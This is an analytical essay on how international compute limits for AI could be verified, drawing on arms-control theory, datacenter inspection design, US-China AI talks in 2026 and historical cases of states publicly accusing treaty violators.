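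Political scientists have a general account of why states refuse inspections that would clear them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could usually agree on limits that left both better off, yet they rarely do. The common explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could simply open its territory. Their own argument has four premises:

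1. Both sides would save money and risk if they could agree not to arm.
2. An agreement will last only if monitoring is likely enough to catch a cheat.
3. It will last only if monitoring doesn't give the watching side too large a military advantage.
4. The access that exposes cheating often exposes military weaknesses too.

If the last effect is strong, no amount of access will work, because any access that reassured the watching state would leave the state granting it vulnerable.

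Coe and Vaynman turn this into a mathematical model in which a state under an agreement can secretly try to arm. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the state will comply without admitting inspectors if

[*a* + *τ*(1 − *a*)] × *D* ≥ *aW* − *k*.

Here *a* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side's spies and satellites notice an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *D* is the value of the agreement, which the state loses if the other side finds out. *W* is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

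Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10 percent, *D* is 10, *W* is 60 and *k* is 1. The gain from cheating is then 5. If satellites and spies would notice 20 percent of attempts, the expected loss is only 2.8, and the state will cheat. The chance of detection has to reach about 45 percent before complying is the better choice. If observation from outside can't achieve that, the state has to let inspectors in, and the danger to its secrets starts to matter.

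The model assumes that everyone learns at once when a secret effort succeeds. That may be true of a new missile force, but a government could keep a newly trained AI system secret. It would then risk less by cheating, and the monitors would need to catch a larger share of attempts.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases. Iraq, which on their account had nothing to hide, obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered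 weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little.

By Coe and Vaynman's count, the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of all military build-up in the past two centuries. That share doesn't prove that fear of exposure was decisive in each case, and other scholars, including the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block an agreement only because fear of exposure keeps each government from offering the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. The two explanations are hard to separate because either would lead a government to refuse inspectors.

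If the Cold War pattern held for AI, the first compute limits would be ones that states could check without entering each other's buildings. That favours a high ceiling, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, over one that a few hundred hidden chips could break. Exceeding the high ceiling takes a cluster that satellites can probably find.

### Datacenters that serve everyone at once

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies agreements on technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Daley's summary, the two properties that matter are how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry.

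Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from everything else, so a state can let others count them without revealing much. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets. Daley thinks this helps explain why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors, along with disputes over export controls and defensive research.

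He places AI datacenters between the two. A large cluster is conspicuous, which makes it more like a silo. But the same cluster may serve a chatbot company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon, and the chips look the same throughout. To check whether a training run had stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how heavily they were used and what they were computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support its armed forces, and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

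Even data that looks harmless can reveal sensitive information when combined. A series of short reports confirming compliance may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of broken chips may show how reliable a country's computing is. Daley adds that a state has to consider what rivals could infer from the stored data years later with better AI. A government can't easily estimate that risk, so it may assume the worst.

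A more immediate worry is that inspections could help other states target the host's facilities. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies who gather information for limited strikes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits sabotage and military attacks on dangerous AI projects, so a host could reasonably fear that an inspector's sketch of the cooling system would be passed to a foreign air force.

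A state's willingness to admit inspectors depends heavily on how the compute limit is worded. Inspectors can enforce a limit on clusters by counting chips, but to enforce a limit on training they have to examine the work itself, which is what the host most wants to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

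### Managed access to a datacenter

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let a host protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, or asking inspectors to pick a sample of rooms rather than see them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion that prompted the inspection in another way.

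A chemical plant could cover its computers during an inspection, but a datacenter would need different restrictions because its computers are what the inspectors have come to see. The table shows one way to separate what inspectors need from what the host could withhold.

| Question | What inspectors need to see | What the host could withhold | What may leak anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site hold AI chips? | The inside of servers that the inspectors choose, with the power off | Screens, software and stored data | The chip models and server design |
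| How many are there? | Every room with enough power and cooling, and the racks in it | Papers, and offices after a look from the doorway | How much computing power the host can call on |
| Are they on the register? | Serial numbers | Names of owners and customers | How the host obtained the chips |
| What have they computed? | Work logs, network records or stored models, or a repeat of the work | Very little | Methods, data and military uses |

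The first three questions are enough to establish a breach of a cluster limit. Revealing how the host obtained its chips is sensitive. If American inspectors recorded serial numbers in a Chinese data hall, they could trace which dealers had evaded US export controls. An official who believed the state was complying might refuse inspection for that reason alone, so the parties might have to promise not to use inspection findings to prosecute smugglers.

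Opening only a random sample of servers can protect some secrets, but it works much better for high limits than for low ones. Suppose a host says that all 1,250 servers in a hall are ordinary machines, but 125 of them contain eight H100s each, or 1,000 chips in all. Inspectors who open 29 servers at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 125. But under the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, just three such servers would be a violation. To have the same chance of finding at least one of three, inspectors would have to open about 790 servers, so their access would hardly be restricted.

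Switching off the servers protects the host, because data in a chip's memory disappears within moments of losing power, but it also destroys some of the evidence of what the chips were doing. The two sides could jointly seal the storage drives and leave them in the building until they agree on whether anyone should read them.

To check what chips have computed, Harack and colleagues suggest putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in datacenters and using a separate datacenter that both sides have checked. This second datacenter would run computations designed to keep their contents private. For instance, it could process one state's records and release only the answer to an agreed question. They think rules on datacenter computing can't be verified today but could be with about five years of serious effort. Their method also relies on the host to install the hardware and supply the records,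 and a government with a hidden site would do neither.

Daley wants the evidence of compliance to be technically separable from other information, so that the inspected state doesn't have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore what is irrelevant. He also wants that state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that these reductions would hold up against a major power's intelligence service. Such safeguards also can't control what that service works out by combining an inspector's findings with its satellite images.

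### What a refusal proves

Better managed access makes it easier for innocent states to agree, and a refusal then becomes stronger evidence of guilt. Bayes' rule shows how much stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the probability of a violation at 60 percent before the request, and that guilty states refuse inspections 90 percent of the time. If innocent states refuse half the time, because inspections threaten their secrets, the probability of a violation after a refusal is

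(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 ≈ 73 percent.

If managed access reduces innocent refusals to 10 percent, the same calculation gives 0.54 / 0.58, or 93 percent. Agreement to an inspection also becomes more reassuring, even before inspectors enter the building.

| How often innocent states refuse (illustration) | Suspicion after a refusal | Suspicion after the host agrees |
|---|---|---|
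| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 73% | 23% |
| 10% | 93% | 14% |

The accuser learns nothing from the answer if innocent and guilty states refuse equally often, but the answer can change what the accuser does if innocent states refuse only 10 percent of the time. Under the earlier illustrative thresholds of 50 percent for a public accusation and 90 percent for sabotage, a suspicion of 60 percent would already justify an accusation. A refusal would raise it above the threshold for sabotage, and an agreement would lower it below both. The accuser therefore has as much reason as the host to want managed access, although it is usually presented as a concession to the host.

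A government should be wary of acting on the 93 percent, because that figure assumes innocent states refuse 10 percent of the time, and nobody has measured the true rate. If it were 30 percent, the probability of guilt after a refusal would fall to 82 percent. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors convinced many officials that it still had weapons when it did not, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the resulting doubt contributed to the 2003 war.

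Guilty states can also change their behaviour once others treat refusal as proof. Suppose a guilty host learns that it can clear the building before inspectors arrive, and so refuses only 40 percent of the time. If innocent states still refuse 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises suspicion from 60 percent to 86, but agreement now lowers it only to 50. The accuser then has to rely on what inspectors find, and the host may already have emptied the building.

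### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

North Korea at first resisted an inspection of a suspected nuclear site, then allowed it. In August 1998, American press reports revealed that intelligence agencies had found a very large underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, in the same part of the country as the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Some officials suspected that the tunnels would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would have broken the 1994 agreement freezing North Korea's plutonium programme. Satellite images could show the digging but not what the tunnels were for.

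North Korea denied the allegation. It said Americans could visit the site if they paid $300 million in compensation, and the United States refused to pay for access. But both governments had a lot to lose from a stalemate. The US Congress was threatening to cut off money for the fuel oil that the United States supplied under the 1994 agreement, and a cutoff might have ended the freeze at Yongbyon.

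After several rounds of talks, the United States and North Korea reached a settlement on 16 March 1999. North Korea agreed to invite an American delegation in May and to allow later visits. The United States promised a step towards better political and economic relations, and provided several hundred thousand tons of food aid and support for a potato-growing project. The terms let North Korea say that it had invited guests and received help, while the United States denied that the food was payment for the visit.

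The American team found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. In June 1999 the State Department reported that the site contained no plutonium-producing reactor or reprocessing plant, complete or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and were not well designed for reprocessing. The department couldn't rule out that North Korea had intended the site for some other nuclear purpose. A team visited again in May 2000 and found no sign of any change.

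North Korea's initial resistance to inspection would have been misleading evidence about this site. But its earlier plutonium production was still unexplained, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state can be cheating somewhere other than the suspected site, so an inspection that clears one site should lower suspicion of the whole country only a little.

Paying for access also makes innocent and guilty states alike more willing to admit inspectors, and it gives any government an incentive to dig suspicious-looking holes in the hope of being paid to open them. The United States could afford to pay for one visit, but an agreement that allowed 20 inspections a year could not rely on such payments for long.

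Nine months passed between the press reports and the visit. The delay mattered less for a suspected reactor than it would for chips. Inspectors could learn from the tunnels' dimensions even when the tunnels were empty, and a finished reactor would have been very hard to remove without a trace. A cleared datacenter would still have its power lines, cooling pipes and marks where the racks had stood. Inspectors might conclude that it had once held thousands of computers, but they couldn't show that the computers had contained AI chips. Under the earlier optimistic assumptions, 1,000 hidden H100s could also complete more than 20 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months.

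### What makes agreement more likely

**Reciprocity.** A host may tolerate foreign inspectors more easily if it can send its own in return, because it learns something in exchange for what it reveals and both governments have a reason to behave well on each other's territory. But Coe and Vaynman report that their results are similar when both sides can arm and both can monitor, so reciprocity doesn't remove the conflict between transparency and security. For example, two states that inspect each other's datacenters may both learn more about how to destroy them.

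Reciprocity is also less attractive to the side that is ahead. Daley argues that advance warning of each other's training runs appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expects such a monopoly has little reason to join, because monitoring would mostly help its rival catch up or prepare.

Quotas limit how much a host has to expose. The draft's cap of 20 inspections a year lets a host estimate the worst case before it signs, although a rival could still send all 20 to the same military complex. If the inspections in a quota need no justification, as under New START, they also imply no accusation, so hosts can admit inspectors routinely and a refusal stands out. The draft requires credible information for each challenge inspection, which makes every request somewhat insulting. It could be changed to allow a few visits without stated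 grounds, but innocent hosts might then suspect rivals of using them to spy.

An invitation, unlike a formal demand, can save face for both sides. The host avoids admitting that it was compelled, and the accuser avoids a public defeat if the building is empty. The accuser in the *Yinhe* dispute might have welcomed a quieter procedure. But the inviting host usually chooses the date and the route through the building, which is why the later visits under the Kumchang-ri settlement were valuable.

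**Powerful allies.** An ally that can block sanctions reduces what a state loses by refusing inspection. In the opening illustration, an innocent state with few secrets at risk accepted a loss of 6 to avoid one of 10. If an ally's protection reduced the loss from refusing to 4, the innocent state would refuse too. Protection therefore makes refusals more common and weaker evidence of cheating. The United States and China need no protector, so the main penalties either would face for refusing are whatever the other could impose and the loss of the agreement itself. Losing the agreement is a serious deterrent only if both value it.

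The time needed to empty a site matters most to guilty hosts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a truck carries 25 servers, or 200 chips, and a host can load five trucks an hour around the clock. The host could clear 1,000 chips in an hour, 10,000 in ten hours and 100,000 in about four days. The 24 hours the draft allows after the council's decision would be too short to empty the largest site but ample for one with 10,000 chips. The five days possible under the chemical weapons timetable would be enough to empty a site of any of these sizes.

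Shorter notice makes inspections harder for innocent hosts, who need time to cover equipment and remove papers. Negotiators can ease this conflict by setting separate deadlines for reaching the perimeter and entering the building. If monitors reach the perimeter quickly and check everything that leaves, the host can have another day to protect secrets inside without being able to remove the chips. The draft's searches of departing vehicles and people would prevent removal only if officials arrived in time. Fifty trucks leaving a quiet warehouse overnight might also show up in satellite images, which would give analysts new evidence even if inspectors arrived too late.

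### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are discussing AI, but public accounts of their talks mention no inspections. Past experience suggests inspections would be a difficult subject. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two sides did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

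Talks resumed in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

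War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, rather than arms control. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

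In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Comparing methods is closer to verification than an emergency hotline is, but each country would presumably test its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

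Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

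China and the United States had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News). As of early December, there seemed to be no public report that it had taken place. Officials may have discussed inspections in private, but neither government has said so or publicly proposed a compute limit that inspectors could check.

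Researchers outside government have begun to study the subject. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, drew on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what they could verify together and where the limits lie. Such research can prepare options for negotiators, but Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle. Until they are, it does not help to work out how they could prove compliance without making each other's spying easier.

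That openness is doubtful on both sides. Trump has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to slow its AI development if doing so would leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such threats would raise the cost of refusing to negotiate, but they might also strengthen the Chinese suspicion that limits are a trap, which would give China good reason to keep American inspectors out of its datacenters.

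Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that neither American nor Chinese AI companies currently give their own governments the information that even an incident channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. China has stronger rules but divides oversight among several agencies.

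The incident channel could still give both governments some practice at sharing information without exposing secrets. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A warning that an AI system has escaped its controls reveals something about the laboratory that built it, and a government that won't risk sending such a warning is unlikely to let a foreign inspector open its servers.

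## Telling other countries as a form of pressure

A government that suspects a violation can share its intelligence with the accused state, allies, an international body or the public. It might do so to bring about an inspection, or because it has no hope of getting one. Each choice can put a different kind of pressure on the accused state, but any of them may also help that state work out how the intelligence was collected.

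### Four audiences

A private accusation lets the accused government correct a mistake, or quietly close an illegal site, without admitting anything. The possibility that the accuser will tell other countries next gives it a reason to do so. But the accusation also warns the government, which is a serious drawback if it can load its chips onto trucks within hours. An accuser may therefore prefer to say nothing until it is ready to act. On 18 October 1962, two days after learning that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who told him that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive. Kennedy didn't mention the missiles because he had not yet decided what to do about them.

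Private pressure works best when the accuser has something to withhold. In 1975 the United States concluded that South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes how American officials avoided criticising an ally openly. They pressed Seoul directly, consulted the countries that might sell it nuclear equipment, and leaked their concerns to newspapers. They also threatened to withhold $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on its ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a reprocessing plant, and that December it suspended the weapons programme.

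Allies can add their own sanctions, votes and intelligence, but they may doubt what they are told. Byman (2025), in an essay on how the United States shares intelligence, writes that partners sometimes fear Washington will use it to manipulate their decisions, and that they can be harmed politically if the relationship becomes public. American agencies add to these problems by often barring foreigners from reports that contain nothing very sensitive.

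The allies a country trusts with its intelligence may also be too few to enforce a rule. The United States, for example, might need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to get the IAEA's Board to act, but trust only Britain and Australia with the raw intelligence. In their 2020 book *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson see this mismatch as a common obstacle to enforcing international rules.

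Other states are more likely to regard an international body's conclusions as impartial than a single government's, and the body may have a right to inspect that the government lacks. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes national agencies and international inspectorates as complementary, because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret project and the inspectorates are better placed to confirm or disprove them. The IAEA already compares each state's declaration with inspection results, commercial satellite images, trade data and intelligence from other governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012). However, a government that supplies intelligence loses some control over it, and the inspectorate risks looking like that government's instrument.

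A public accusation reaches everyone, including voters and companies in the accused country's trading partners. It is also nearly impossible to undo. The accuser can't quietly retract a mistake, and the accused government may find it humiliating to give way. Other states that might cheat also learn something about the accuser's methods.

### The cost to sources and methods

Carnegie and Carson call the choice between using intelligence and protecting it a disclosure dilemma. Disclosing evidence can help a state incriminate a violator, but it can also lead those who see the evidence to act in ways that harm the state. The target of a published intercept may switch telephones, and the person who copied a published document may be killed. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed Serbian leaders which mass graves had been found. The leaders then had those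 graves dug up to scatter the evidence.

The public disclosures about Cuba, including the photographs, also damaged the United States' ability to collect intelligence, according to an assessment that the CIA's director circulated in March 1963. Another memo from that month, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Disclosing evidence poses no dilemma if the other side can't adapt or already knows about the method. Every government knows that satellites can photograph its roofs, so sharing such a picture reveals little about how the evidence was collected. But sharing a photograph taken inside a locked server room could expose the source, because only people with a key could have taken it.

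To protect its sources, a government could publish its conclusion without the details. American agencies do something similar with "tearlines", the portions of a report that they have cleared for wider release. Another paper by the National Intelligence University (2024) says that tearlines about terrorism can give people a warning they can act on while protecting the source. But an accusation needs more proof than a warning. Carnegie and Carson point out that an inspectorate can't investigate a conclusion without details, and that other governments have good reason to distrust a conclusion that comes from the accused country's rival.

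An accusation without evidence may do little to persuade a neutral government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government thinks a violation 30 percent likely. It expects the accuser to make the accusation 90 percent of the time if there is a violation and 60 percent of the time if there isn't. The second figure is high because the accuser is a rival and would like to believe the accusation. By Bayes' rule, the accusation alone raises the probability of a violation only to 39 percent. If the accuser provides evidence that it could produce in 90 percent of true cases but only 5 percent of false ones, the probability rises to 89 percent.

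Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes American accusations that Russia had secretly tested nuclear weapons and that Iran had attacked oil tankers. In each case, leaders had to choose between giving enough detail to be believed and protecting their ability to collect more intelligence.

### International bodies that keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can be more useful in handling intelligence if they keep it secret, although scholars have usually valued them for spreading information. A government gives an organisation its sensitive evidence, the staff check it, and the organisation publishes only its conclusion and any supporting material that is safe to release. Other governments get an assessment from a body with less of a stake in the answer, and the source stays hidden.

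For example, the United States helped set up the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal but at first withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, including more closed hearings, American officials began to share more. This helped prosecutors indict several leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling confidential material. Staff they interviewed said leaks were rare, partly because few people see each item. One person admitted that his organisation expected a few states to hack into some of its systems. Governments shared information anyway, because the system still kept it from most other states. A system can therefore be useful without being fully secure, but this is less reassuring for compute, because the states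 best able to break in are also the ones most likely to have a large hidden datacenter.

A statistical study of the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is easier to attribute to better protection than the fall in suspected facilities, which had other possible causes. The IAEA's legal powers also grew in the 1990s, the Cold War had ended, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had made everyone more alert.

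Secrecy also gives informed states power, because they can submit evidence against their enemies and withhold evidence about their friends without outsiders noticing. Russia has complained about this. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) says that Russia objected to IAEA findings based on other states' intelligence, and that specialists changed the agency's system over a decade without properly explaining it to the agency's members.

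*Article X* in the online version of the draft AI agreement provides for secure reporting channels and allows the international agency to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But the version by Scher and colleagues requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. Read literally, this means that if France reported a hidden site in China, the Technical Body would have to pass the evidence to Beijing, so France would do better to tell Washington privately. Confidential reporting would work only for evidence against third countries, unless negotiators added an exception for intelligence about the two powers.

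### When publicity weakens a rule

Carnegie and Carson argue in their 2018 article that exposing violations can weaken a rule, although most people assume it strengthens the rule. States may comply partly because they believe that nearly everyone else does, so learning about a violation makes breaking the rule seem less shameful. A state may also break the rule to defend itself if the violation threatens it directly.

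Their mathematical model has three states. One breaks the rule, a second doesn't know about the violation, and a third, the enforcer, does. The enforcer should expose the violation if that would make the violator stop, because the second state then has nothing to fear, or if the second state would comply regardless. It should hide the violation only if the violator won't stop and the news would lead the second state to break the rule too.

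An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. One state is violating an agreement and ten others comply. If the enforcer stays silent, each of the ten violates with a probability of 2 percent, so the expected number of violators is 1 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.2. If the enforcer goes public and the violator stops, assume that nobody violates. If the violator carries on, each of the ten follows with a probability of 15 percent, giving 1 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.5 violators. Let *r* be the chance that exposure makes the violator stop. Going public then leads to fewer violations if

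(1 − *r*) × 2.5 < 1.2,

which means if *r* is above 52 percent. If only 5 percent of the others would follow the violator's example, *r* has to exceed only 20 percent.

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1960s and found that the United States hid what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, American officials thought they could not stop the programme and that other countries might respond by starting their own. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote about Israel in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In the other eight cases, officials either expected pressure to work or saw little risk that other countries would follow. They expected Brazil to resist, for example, but disclosed its activities because they thought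 Argentina, its main rival, was unlikely to build a bomb in response.

The pattern fits the theory, with some qualifications. Carnegie and Carson judged the risks in each case themselves, and they admit that other motives could also explain American silence about Pakistan. They count private sharing with other governments as publicity, so their cases compare telling someone with telling no one and are weaker evidence about public exposure. The archives show that officials feared other states would follow, which is not evidence that those states would have. Officials also misjudged some violators. They expected North Korea to yield to pressure, but it eventually built a bomb.

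Concealing violations can also encourage more of them, because states that know the enforcer sometimes does this can't treat its silence as evidence that others are complying. Suppose this suspicion raises each of the ten states' chance of violating from 2 to 10 percent. The expected number of violators under silence is then 2 instead of 1.2, and going public becomes the better choice once *r* is above 20 percent. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fear of this effect may partly explain why states gave the IAEA more power after 1991, when the world discovered how far Iraq's nuclear weapons program had advanced.

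A new compute limit would be vulnerable to both effects. Few states would have a long record of complying with it, and states might see a rival's hidden cluster as a direct threat. The United States could therefore be tempted to keep quiet about a Gulf state's cluster to avoid encouraging others. That makes sense if the danger is a race in which each new competitor adds to the risk, but not if the danger is a single AI system that nobody can control. In that case, the hidden project could cause the catastrophe even if every other state complied.

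### Five public accusations

| Case | What the accuser showed | Who was persuaded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Photographs from spy planes | US allies and Latin American governments | The Soviet Union removed the missiles after a blockade and a deal |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989 | A radar's location and direction | Eventually the Soviet government itself | Construction stopped in 1987; Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 |
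| Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Satellite images, intercepted calls and drawings | Much of the American public, but not France, Russia or China | The United States invaded and found no stockpiles |
| Fordow enrichment plant, 2009 | The existence and purpose of a hidden site | US allies and most of the IAEA's Board | Iran admitted inspectors within weeks but finished the plant |
| Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014–2019 | Little at first, later the missile's name and how Russia had tested it | All of NATO by December 2018 | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended |

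The Cuban photographs are the classic success. On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed them to the Security Council after his Soviet counterpart refused to say whether the missiles existed. Stevenson needed them because a year earlier he had unknowingly shown the UN a misleading photograph of an aircraft, which concealed the CIA's part in the Bay of Pigs invasion. Using the photographs also protected a more secret source. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the United States and Britain were relying on information from Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence, and that the public learned this only later.

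Even with these photographs, the audience had to trust the labels that analysts had added. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the first pictures looked to him like a field being cleared for a farm. The pictures won support for the blockade, but they weren't enough to get the missiles removed. Moscow withdrew them under the threat of an attack, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

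Colin Powell's presentation to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 resembled Stevenson's, with labelled satellite images of trucks and bunkers. This time the labels were wrong, because they rested on the previous year's flawed intelligence estimate. Nine days later, the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that the movement of munitions at one of the sites could just as easily have been routine. The speech didn't win over the governments that opposed an invasion, and it made later accusations less credible. When the British parliament voted in 2013 against military action over Syria's use of chemical weapons, Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

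The Krasnoyarsk radar violation was easier to prove because the rule concerned something visible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a huge one under construction deep inside Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished building in 1987 and stopped work on it soon afterwards. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

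By then the United States had made the radar's removal a condition for a new agreement on long-range weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that agreement. The evidence had hardly changed since 1983, but Moscow had a new government with more to gain by admitting the truth. The case therefore shows that patient pressure can work, but it offers little help to anyone who has to stop a training run within months.

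American agencies had watched the site at Fordow, inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, for several years before Iran told the IAEA in September 2009 that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they had known about the plant and accused Iran of hiding it. According to Hibbs, the revelation took Russia by surprise. In November the IAEA's Board called on Iran to stop construction, and in June 2010 Russia and China voted for new UN sanctions, though they also had other reasons. Iran still began enriching uranium at Fordow about two years after the announcement. It stopped in 2016 under a broader deal that lifted sanctions, but later resumed.

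Russia's violation with the 9M729 missile took longest to prove. The intermediate-range missile treaty banned ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and photographs don't show a missile's range. The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014, but gave few details. In November 2018, the director of national intelligence finally explained that Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and over a short distance from a mobile one. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence confirmed the violation. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation on 4 December.

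Russia responded in January 2019 by showing journalists and foreign officials a launcher and what it said was the missile's container, and claimed the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. The United States dismissed the display because it couldn't show how far the missile could fly. The treaty ended that August, which removed any legal limit on the missile. NATO's endorsement did help the alliance stay united and put the blame on Moscow, which may have been all the allies still hoped for.

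Persuading other governments that a violation occurred is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to stop it. NATO was fully persuaded that Russia's 9M729 missile was a violation, but Russia kept the missile. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1976, although few governments had seen any evidence of it. The violators that stopped stood to gain or lose something the accuser controlled. These are famous cases, and successful private warnings are less likely to become famous, so the list probably makes quiet disclosure look rarer and less effective than it is.

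### What a government could show about a datacenter

Researchers can now make some public accusations without secret sources. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short clip from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area in the desert. China had covered the silos there with inflatable domes, partly to hide them from satellites. Korda (2026), who helped with the later searches, reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers used the same kind of dome to find three more fields, with room for 320 silos, within a month in 2021. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the discoveries.

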